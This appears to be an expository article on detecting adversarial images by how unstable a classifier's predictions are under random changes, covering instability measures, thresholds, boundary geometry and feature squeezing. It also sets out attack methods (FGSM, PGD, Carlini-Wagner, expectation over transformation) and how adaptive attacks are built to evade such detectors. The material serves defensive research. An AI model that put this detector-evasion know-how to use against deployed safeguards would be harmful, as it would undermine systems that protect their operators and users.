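# Detecting adversarial inputs by the instability of a model's predictions under random changes

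## Adversarial inputs and the measures of instability

An adversarial input is an image that someone has deliberately made small changes to so that an image classifier, a program that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, mislabels it. The changes are often too faint for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and researchers have developed new attacks and defences since.

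Adding a little noise to an adversarial image, blurring it, rotating it by two degrees or compressing it often changes the classifier's wrong label, while the same changes usually leave the label of an ordinary photograph intact. A detector can use this difference by running the classifier on the input and on several random views, which are copies of the input, each with a random change too mild to alter the true label. It then measures how much the outputs vary and flags the input if they vary a lot. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses six kinds of change: rotation, brightness, Gaussian noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Each view requires one more run of the classifier, so a prediction with ten views takes about eleven times as much computation.

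### Logits, margin and confidence

For every class $i$ the classifier computes a raw score $z_i$, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits. Suppose an image gets logits of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. The label is cat, the margin is 3 and the confidence is about 0.95.

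A label flips when a change to the image moves the logits far enough to erase the margin. Margin and confidence carry much the same information, but confidence levels off near 1. With two classes, margins of 10 and 15 both give a confidence above 0.9999, although the logit difference must change by 50% more to flip the label in the second case.

### How attackers make adversarial inputs

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) defines an adversarial input as an image $x'$ that lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the original $x$ and receives a different label. The distance is usually the largest change to any pixel value, and $\varepsilon$, the attacker's budget, limits that change. A budget of 3/255, for example, lets the attacker raise or lower every pixel value by up to three steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

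So small a budget is enough because the changes add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change per pixel stays tiny while the effect grows with the number of pixels, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and turned it into the fast gradient sign method:

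$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, for a network with parameters $\theta$ and a true label $y$. The method works out whether raising each pixel would raise or lower the loss, then moves every pixel once, by $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises it. In the best-known demonstration, it changed a network's label for a photograph from panda to gibbon with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ (on a scale from 0 to 1), one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images at an average confidence of 97.6%, so a defender who looks only for low confidence will miss many adversarial inputs.

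Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the same move in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its limit. They usually start from a random point inside the budget and often restart several times. PGD has become the standard benchmark attack for defences, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes, and a name such as PGD-40 gives the number of steps.

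The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the size of the change, the second is the lead that other classes still hold over $t$, and $c$ sets the balance between them. At $\kappa = 0$, the wrong label only has to barely win. A larger $\kappa$ requires it to win by a margin of $\kappa$. The choice of $\kappa$ matters a great deal for any detector that depends on the wrong label being easy to dislodge.

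### Measures that count labels

Write $\hat y_0$ for the label of the input and $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_N$ for the labels of its $N$ random views. The flip rate is the share of views whose label differs from the input's:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \neq \hat y_0]$$

Kalita and Singh report its complement, the share of views that keep the label, and call it label stability. Prediction inconsistency leaves the input's own label out and asks how far the views disagree with one another. It is the share of views outside the most common label:

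$$\text{inconsistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = c]$$

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, a detector that combines five instability measures, use both formulas with ten views.

Suppose a model labels an input cat, and labels four of its ten views cat, five dog and one fox. Six views have a different label from the input, so the flip rate is 0.6. Five views have a label other than dog, the most common one, so the inconsistency is 0.5. If the model labelled all ten views dog, the flip rate would be 1, but the inconsistency would be 0 because every view would have the same label.

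The second case matters in practice. If an attacker has disguised a picture of a dog as a cat, and the random changes undo the disguise every time, the defender should hope to see ten votes for dog, but inconsistency does not detect the attack. Inconsistency also can never exceed the flip rate, because the most common label has at least as many votes as the input's label. Unlike the flip rate, though, it distinguishes views that all move to one class from views that scatter over many.

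Both measures are coarse. With ten views, the flip rate can take only eleven values, and it is also noisy. If a random change flips an image's label half the time, the flip rate over ten views has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so one test of that image might give 0.3 and the next 0.7.

### Measures on probabilities and features

A view can keep its label and still lose most of its confidence. Prediction shift picks this up by comparing the full set of class probabilities before and after a change $T$:

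$$\text{prediction shift} = \sum_c \big|p_c(x) - p_c(T(x))\big|$$

The prediction shift runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for predictions with no class in common. Feature squeezing, one of the earliest detectors of this family, makes a similar comparison but uses a simplified copy of the image instead of a random view. Kalita and Singh measure only the change in top-class confidence, and point out that this misses a change from 90% cat to 90% dog because the confidence stays the same. The prediction shift in that case is 1.6.

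The defender can also look inside the network. A neural network reaches its logits through a series of layers, and the list of numbers that layer $\ell$ computes for an image is its features at that layer, $f_\ell(x)$. Layerwise similarity is the cosine of the angle between the input's features and those of its views. Boughdiri and colleagues average the views' features first:

$$\text{similarity}_\ell = \cos\Big(f_\ell(x),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_\ell(x_i)\Big)$$

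One could equally compute a cosine for each view and average those. A value of 1 means that the two sets of features point the same way, so here a *low* value is the warning sign. Feature drift is the plain distance that the features travel:

$$\text{drift}_\ell = \big\|f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(T(x))\big\|_2$$

Cosine similarity and drift can rank the same changes in opposite order. Suppose a layer has only two features, and their values for an input are (3, 4). Doubling them to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 1 and produces a drift of 5. Swapping them to (4, 3) lowers the cosine to 0.96 but produces a drift of only 1.4. Drift also depends on the scale of a layer's values, so the same drift may mean different things in different layers.

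### Entropy and disagreement

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a prediction $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With natural logarithms, it is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches $\log K$ when $K$ classes share it equally. Given the predictions $p_1, \dots, p_N$ of the random views and their average $\bar p$, there are two ways to combine them. Mean entropy takes the entropy of each prediction and averages the results. Entropy of the mean averages the predictions first. The difference between them is the mutual information:

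$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{entropy of the mean}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)}_{\text{mean entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, set out these quantities for a network with internal randomness. They run $N$ random versions of the network on one image, while a detector with random views runs one network on $N$ versions of the image, but the arithmetic is the same. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, show that mutual information equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between the single predictions and their average. This divergence cannot be negative, so the entropy of the mean is never below the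 mean entropy.

Suppose a model predicts (0.99, 0.01) for one view of an input and (0.01, 0.99) for another. Each prediction has an entropy of about 0.06, so the mean entropy is also about 0.06. The average of the two predictions is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of about 0.69. The mutual information is the difference between these two entropies, about 0.64. A detector that relied on mean entropy would treat the prediction for this input as confident, even though the two views give contradictory predictions.

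The entropy of the mean can also be high because an input is ambiguous. Smith and Gal give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Every prediction splits the probability between the two classes in the same way, so the entropy of the mean is high and the mutual information is low. This makes mutual information the better choice for separating disagreement between predictions from ambiguity in the input. However, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the mean. An attack that raises the probability of the wrong class also lowers entropy, and if the averaged prediction ends up confident, the mutual information must be small too.

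The table applies the output measures to an input with the prediction (0.99 cat, 0.01 dog) and two views.

| Predictions of the two views (cat, dog) | Flip rate | Inconsistency | Average prediction shift | Mean entropy | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
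| (0.01, 0.99) and (0.01, 0.99) | 1 | 0 | 1.96 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| (0.60, 0.40) and (0.60, 0.40) | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

The first and third rows have identical entropies, so all three entropy measures miss the same case as prediction inconsistency, in which every view reverts confidently to the true class. Detecting this case requires comparing the views' predictions with the model's prediction for the input itself.

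### Detection rates, false alarms and thresholds

A detector reduces its measures to one suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Layerwise similarity has to be negated first, because low values are the suspicious ones. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Papers can differ on which adversarial inputs they count. Wan and Yang (2026), who present the *VoteAlign* detector for the image-and-text model CLIP, count only successful attacks, where the classifier was right before the alteration and wrong after it.

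Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first against the second over all thresholds. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, ordinary inputs tend to score as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

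A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If 5% of ordinary images score above every adversarial input and the other 95% score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.95. But a defender who can tolerate only 1% false alarms must set the threshold within the scores of that top 5%, where the detector catches no attacks. Wan and Yang point out more generally that at a low false alarm rate, a small number of high-scoring ordinary images determine the threshold, so good average separation may not help.

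Low false alarm rates matter because attacks are presumably rare. If 1,000 images in a million are adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of them with a 2% false alarm rate raises 950 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones.

Defenders usually set the threshold using only ordinary images because they cannot know in advance what attacks will look like, as *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) argues. They score a calibration set of ordinary images, choose a tolerable false alarm rate $\alpha$, and put the threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the scores. That paper uses $\alpha = 0.02$, so 2% of the calibration images score above the threshold.

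Future images are another matter. The paper calibrates on 100 images per dataset, so two or three high scorers decide where the line falls. Wan and Yang use a stricter rule, which takes the $k$-th smallest of $n$ calibration scores, where $k$ is the smallest rank that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}(1-\alpha)^i \alpha^{n-i} \le \delta$$

The true false alarm rate then exceeds $\alpha$ with probability at most $\delta$. A sample of 100 calibration images guarantees little. If the threshold is the 98th of the 100 sorted scores, the true rate exceeds 2% about two times in three. Setting the threshold at the highest score still leaves a 13% chance of exceeding 2%, and lowering that chance to 5% takes at least 149 images. Wan and Yang calibrate on 50,000. The guarantee covers only the population that the defender sampled, so a larger sample doesn't help if the images in use come from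 a different source than the calibration images.

Coarse measures also limit the defender's choice of false alarm rate. A flip rate over ten views moves in steps of 0.1, so one threshold may give a false alarm rate of 3% and the next 0.8%, with nothing in between.

### Plain and adaptive attacks

A plain attack targets only the classifier, without knowledge of the detector, while an adaptive attack targets both at once. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) add an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it but not its parameters. Such an attacker can train a substitute detector, attack that, and hope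 that the resulting inputs also fool the original.

An attack is adaptive only if it is designed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. In Wan and Yang's main threat model, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and gradients but optimises only for a wrong label, and the detectors score the finished images afterwards, so the attack is not adaptive. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum". They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Random views fit that principle reasonably well, because the attacker may know that the detector adds noise, and how much, but cannot know the particular noise if the detector draws it afresh each time.

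To build an adaptive attack, the attacker typically adds the detector's score to the quantity that the attack minimises:

$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{fool}}(x') + \lambda\, s(x') \quad \text{within the budget}$$

$L_{\text{fool}}$ is low when the classifier gives the wrong label, $s$ is the suspicion score, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. If $s$ is a flip rate, it has no useful gradient, because a count of labels stays constant under tiny changes to the image. The attacker therefore needs a smooth substitute, such as the average probability of the wrong label across the views. Because the views are random, the attacker averages over many draws. JPEG compression involves rounding, which also blocks gradients, so the attacker needs an approximation that lets them through.

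An adaptive attack may therefore fail because it is poorly constructed. Carlini and Wagner warn that the obvious choice of loss function often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. For randomised defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness to a single known value and running the attack again. If it still fails, the attack itself may well be at fault.

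## Why random changes often undo an adversarial one

### A flat boundary

In a linear classifier with two classes, the images on which the two logits tie form a flat surface, the decision boundary. An image's distance $r$ from this boundary is its margin divided by the length of the vector of weight differences. Suppose a defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. The part of the noise that runs parallel to the boundary has no effect on the label. The part that points straight towards the boundary or away from it is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The label flips when this number carries the image further than $r$ towards the boundary, which happens with probability

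$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. With values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise has a length of about $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. A clean image at distance 1 from the boundary still almost never flips, because the boundary is ten standard deviations away. An attacked image 0.05 past the boundary flips 31% of the time and has a 97.5% chance of flipping at least once in ten random views. An attacked image 0.5 past the boundary flips about three times in ten million.

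Minimal attacks are unstable because they end close to the boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$, for example, leaves the image barely on the wrong side. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, use this closeness to recover the true label. They attack the adversarial input again until its label changes, since the nearest other class is often the original one. They expect this to be harder for attacks without access to gradients, which tend to end further from the boundary, and for attacks that aim for a class the model considered very unlikely.

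Closeness to the boundary does not explain why a confident attack should be unstable. PGD usually keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and may finish far past the boundary. If the boundary were flat, such an image would be as stable as a clean one. Also, $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ is below one half for every positive $r$, so noise across a single flat boundary can't flip more than half of the views on average. Higher flip rates require a curved boundary, a region with several boundaries nearby, or a change other than adding random noise.

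### Why noise must be so much longer than an attack

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest change of any kind that flips an image's label with the smallest change that does so within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. Call these changes $r^*$ and $r^*_S$. For a linear classifier on inputs with $d$ dimensions, they proved that with high probability

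$$\|r^*_S\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2$$

up to constants that approach 1 as $m$ grows. With $m = 1$ the subspace is a single random direction, and the noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the best attack. A random direction in $d$ dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one: a random step of length 1 typically makes only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of progress towards the boundary. The factor is 55 for CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 for a typical ImageNet photograph (ImageNet is a much larger collection, with 1,000 classes in its usual form).

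This agrees with the calculation above. Noise of length $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ moves an image by about $\sigma$ perpendicular to the boundary, so it flips images whose distance from the boundary is on the order of $\sigma$ or less. This holds on both sides of the boundary. An attacked image at distance 0.05 starts to flip at a noise length of roughly 3, while a clean image at distance 1 can withstand noise of length about 55.

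The theorem covers the curved boundaries of neural networks only if the curvature is small. The allowed curvature shrinks in proportion to $m/d$, so the condition is very strict for a single random direction. To test the prediction, Fawzi and colleagues measured both changes on 1,000 images for each of several networks, from a small one for handwritten digits to VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier. The average ratio of measured to predicted length was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network, even when the subspace had only a hundredth of the dimensions. The agreement is close, but the tests did not include $m = 1$, which matters most for random views and is where the theorem's constants are loosest.

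The intermediate cases are bad for defenders. An attacker who can optimise within a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the best attack, which may still be too faint to see on a large photograph. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to sparse noise, correlated Gaussian noise and the rounding of pixel values.

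### Errors in noise and adversarial inputs

The flip formula also works in reverse. If a linear model mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of a clean image, the nearest error lies at distance

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through an example on CIFAR-10 with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$. If a linear model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original. The noisy copies lie about 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. A linear model that makes a few mistakes on very noisy images must therefore also make mistakes on images that look identical to the original.

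They then checked real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line that the linear formula predicts. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the error rate for one class is a poor guide to how close errors of other classes are.

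One result needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Suppose a model mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem about how sets spread in high dimensions, then implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary keeps the errors farthest away for a given error rate. The bound applies to distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean image.

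The link between the two kinds of error makes some false alarms unavoidable for a detector. Noise changes the model's prediction for an ordinary image close to a boundary, just as it does for a minimal attack. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found a small group of such images among 1,000 from the CIFAR-10 test set. Stronger noise doesn't solve the problem. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that, in experiments on telling cats from aeroplanes, random noise had little effect on how many images an attacker could alter successfully. Very large noise may have removed some of the smallest attacks, but it also caused a significant drop in accuracy.

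### Early measurements of survival

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They reported the destruction rate, which is the share of images that the classifier got right again after the transformation, among those it got right before the attack and wrong after it. This is stricter than a flip rate, because a change from one wrong label to another doesn't count.

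They tried three attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. The basic iterative method repeats that step, like PGD without the random start. The least-likely-class method also takes many steps, but towards the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. Each experiment used 102 images, either chosen at random or selected because the attack had succeeded with a confidence of at least 0.8. The table gives the destruction rates, with budgets measured on a scale from 0 to 255.

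| Attack | Budget 2, random images | Budget 2, confident attacks | Budget 16, random images | Budget 16, confident attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 61.1% | 49.5% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% | 80.8% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 82.1% | 93.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

For the single-step attack, the results fit the flat picture, with larger budgets and more confident labels surviving better. But for the iterative attacks, confident successes were more fragile than average ones, which surprised Kurakin and colleagues. They suggested that iterative attacks reach high confidence through fine adjustments between pixels, which the printer and camera then disturb. The samples are small, but the difference is in the same direction for both iterative attacks at all four budgets they tried.

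They also applied digital transformations to 1,000 images with a budget of 16. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks. None of the transformations undid every attack. Brightness and contrast changes, which undid the fewest attacks, are two of the six changes that Kalita and Singh use for their random views.

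Blur can exceed the ceiling of one half because it can remove much of the attack, rather than just pushing the image in a random direction. If an attacked image is $x + \delta$ and the blur is a linear operation $B$, the blurred image is $Bx + B\delta$. When the attack $\delta$ is mostly fine detail, the blur removes most of it and keeps the broad shapes in $x$, so the true label can return every time. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, although less evenly. Both methods would remove much less of an attack made of coarse patterns.

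### Curved boundaries

Noise has no such preference for removing the attack, so it needs help from the shape of the boundary. Curvature measures how fast a surface bends, and is the inverse of the radius of the circle that fits it best. Suppose the boundary curls around the attacked image with an average curvature of $\bar\kappa$. The noise carries the image a long way sideways, about $\sigma\sqrt{d-1}$ in total, and over that distance the boundary closes in by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\kappa\sigma^2(d-1)$. The flip probability becomes roughly

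$$P(\text{flip}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\kappa\,\sigma^2(d-1) - r}{\sigma}\right)$$

The attacked image was 0.5 past the boundary, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 3,072 dimensions. If $\bar\kappa$ is 0.05, the boundary bends very gently, with a radius of 20. This bend still shortens the image's effective distance to the boundary by 0.77, more than the original 0.5, so the prediction flips over 99% of the time instead of almost never. The same boundary bends away from the clean image, so that image's effective distance rises from 1 to 1.77. In high dimensions, a slight bend is enough to make a confident attack unstable and an ordinary image more stable.

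The distance the boundary closes in grows with $\sigma^2$, while the random movement grows only with $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.03$ the boundary closes in by just 0.07, and the same attacked image looks perfectly stable. The same pattern appears below with the CLIP model.

The calculation assumes that the boundary bends equally in all directions. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the boundary's curvature in two CIFAR-10 networks near 1,000 images, and found the boundary almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Many images shared the same curved directions, and adversarial changes lay along these directions much more than random noise did. A subspace of 200 such directions captured 0.60 to 0.64 of the length of an adversarial change, against 0.25 for random noise. The average curvature was negative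 near natural images and positive when measured from minimally attacked ones, and Fawzi and colleagues used this difference to build a detector. The log-odds test, described later, measures a related shift towards the true class.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, have since measured the boundary in many more directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly from one direction to the next. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature close to natural images was mostly negative, meaning that the boundary bowed away from the image. However, at every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved toward the image in some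 directions and away from it in others.

Their results count against an older explanation that adversarial inputs lie in tiny isolated pockets. Gaussian noise in high dimensions has a nearly fixed length, so if the pocket were a small sphere, noise longer than its radius would almost always move the image out of it. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) uses this reasoning to estimate the chance that an attack survives noise, but it assumes the region is an isolated sphere to get a tight bound and does not measure the region's shape.

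Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, had already tested the idea of pockets. For each of three classifiers, they took 125 pairs of clean and adversarial images and added noise to each image 100 times. The clean images were much more stable. However, they needed noise considerably stronger than the original attack to move the adversarial images entirely out of the wrong class, and isolated points would not require such strong noise. On ImageNet, nearly every image either kept its label in all 100 trials or lost it in all 100. With symmetric noise, a single flat boundary could hardly make an image lose its label every time. A large region with a gently curved edge could produce both outcomes, and so could a region squeezed between several classes.

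Yuezhang and Wei tested a simpler model that is close to the flat picture. They assumed that an image becomes adversarial once its change has a large enough component along one special direction, and that all other directions hardly matter. Among changes of a fixed length, the successful ones then form a cap around that direction. To test this, they gradually turned the change from a random direction to the one PGD had found, keeping its length constant. For a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the path. The model explains well why random noise of the same length as an attack rarely fools a classifier. It is less useful for explaining detection, where the noise starts from the attacked image and is usually much longer than the attack, so small bends in the neglected directions can add up.

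Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, makes the decision boundary flatter and moves it further from natural images, as Paiton and colleagues also found. Confident attacks on such models should therefore be more stable under noise, and detectors that rely on instability should lose part of their signal. Paiton and colleagues did not test detectors.

### Attacks built to survive

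In 2017, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reported that changing the distance between the camera and an attacked object disrupted most attacks severely. The attacks in question took no account of the camera's position. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker can include such changes in the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one input that receives a chosen wrong label $y_t$ on average over a whole distribution $T$ of transformations:

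$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, D\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ measures how different the attacked and original images look after the same transformation, and $\lambda$ sets how much visible change the attacker accepts. At each step the attacker draws a batch of random transformations, computes the gradient through each one, averages the gradients and adjusts the input. With repeated steps, the averaging strengthens changes that work across the batch more than changes that work for only one exact arrangement of pixels.

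"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first describes attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, designed to survive random scaling, translation, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, changes of brightness, and noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. On 1,000 new random transformations of each attacked image, Inception v3 gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. Under the same transformations, it gave the original photographs their correct label only 70.0% of the time. These figures are not quite flip rates, because the classifier gets some originals wrong even before any transformation. They still show that an attacked image can be more stable than an ordinary one, in which case a detector based on flips would have an AUROC below 0.5.

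The method also works on solid objects when the transformation includes rendering a three-dimensional model. Across 200 combinations of object and target class, the classifier gave the simulated objects the target label in 83.4% of random poses. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed two of the objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10.

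Making an adversarial input this stable requires a larger change to the image. In the flat example above, a minimal attack has to move a clean image by 1. To keep the flip rate to 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, the attacker has to finish 0.23 past the boundary, which makes the attack 23% longer. If the boundary also closes in by 0.77, as in the curved example, the attacker has to finish about 1 past it, which doubles the attack's length to 2. A limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a total length of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10, which is enough for the flat case but not for the curved one. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that wider ranges of transformations generally require larger changes. Replacing every pixel with a random value would defeat any attack, but it would also make the true label unrecoverable.

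Using a kind of random change that the attacker did not plan for may not protect a defender. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that optimises an image to withstand Gaussian noise alone. The resulting images also survived other image transformations much better than those from standard attacks.

Very strong randomness does limit expectation over transformation. Yuezhang and Wei studied a defence that passes each image through a diffusion model, an image generator that adds noise and then removes it, before classifying the result. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the defended classifier was 71.9% accurate under ordinary PGD and 59.3% accurate under PGD with expectation over transformation. When they used the same random numbers for the attack and the test, accuracy fell to 23.7%. The averaged attack's direction had a correlation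 of only 0.17 with that of the best attack for the random numbers in use.

They conclude that most of the apparent robustness came from the attacker's difficulty in finding good gradients. A defender who draws fresh random numbers keeps that advantage against this attack, but they predict that a better-aligned attack, perhaps one that averages over many more samples, would reduce it. Most detectors use random changes such as rotations of a few degrees or light noise, which vary the classifier's input far less than a diffusion model does, so averaging should help an attacker much more against these detectors.

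## Feature squeezing: comparing predictions before and after simplifying the image

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used the fragility of attacks to detect them. They observed that image formats allow far more variation than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker more ways to alter an image. A 24-bit colour pixel can take about 16.8 million values, but people recognise most objects with far fewer. Their detector simplifies, or squeezes, the image, runs the unchanged classifier on both versions and raises an alarm if the two predictions differ too much. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) still lists feature squeezing among the best-established detectors that filter the input.

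A squeezer always turns the same image into the same output, unlike a random change. This difference hardly matters against a plain attack, because the attacker has planned for neither a fixed filter nor a random one, and both can disturb the attack for the reasons given in the previous section. Feature squeezing works like a random-view detector, but with two or three fixed views. An adaptive attacker benefits from the fixed views because they can compute exactly what each squeezer will do.

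### Three ways to simplify an image

The simplest squeezer reduces colour depth. To keep $b$ bits, it moves every pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1 to the nearest of $2^b$ evenly spaced levels:

$$v \mapsto \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b-1)\,v\big)}{2^b-1}$$

At one bit, every pixel value becomes 0 or 1. This suits MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. If an attack adds 0.3 to a value below 0.2, the result is still below the cutoff of 0.5, so rounding erases the change.

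In photographs, the values spread over the whole scale, and rounding works differently. Suppose the levels are $s$ apart and an attack raises a value by a smaller amount $\delta$. Rounding then moves the value up by a full level, $s$, with a probability of about $\delta/s$. The average change is still $\delta$, but rounding also adds an error that behaves much like noise. With four bits on CIFAR-10, this error has a length of about 1.1, which is about three times the length of the changes made by the Carlini-Wagner attacks that Xu and colleagues used, which are designed to minimise that length.

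Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, usually 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 pixels. It mostly preserves edges but removes isolated pixels that differ sharply from their neighbors, so it works best against attacks that change a few pixels a lot. Non-local means averages the current patch with similar patches from a larger window, such as 13 by 13 pixels. Fine noise cancels out because it differs from patch to patch.

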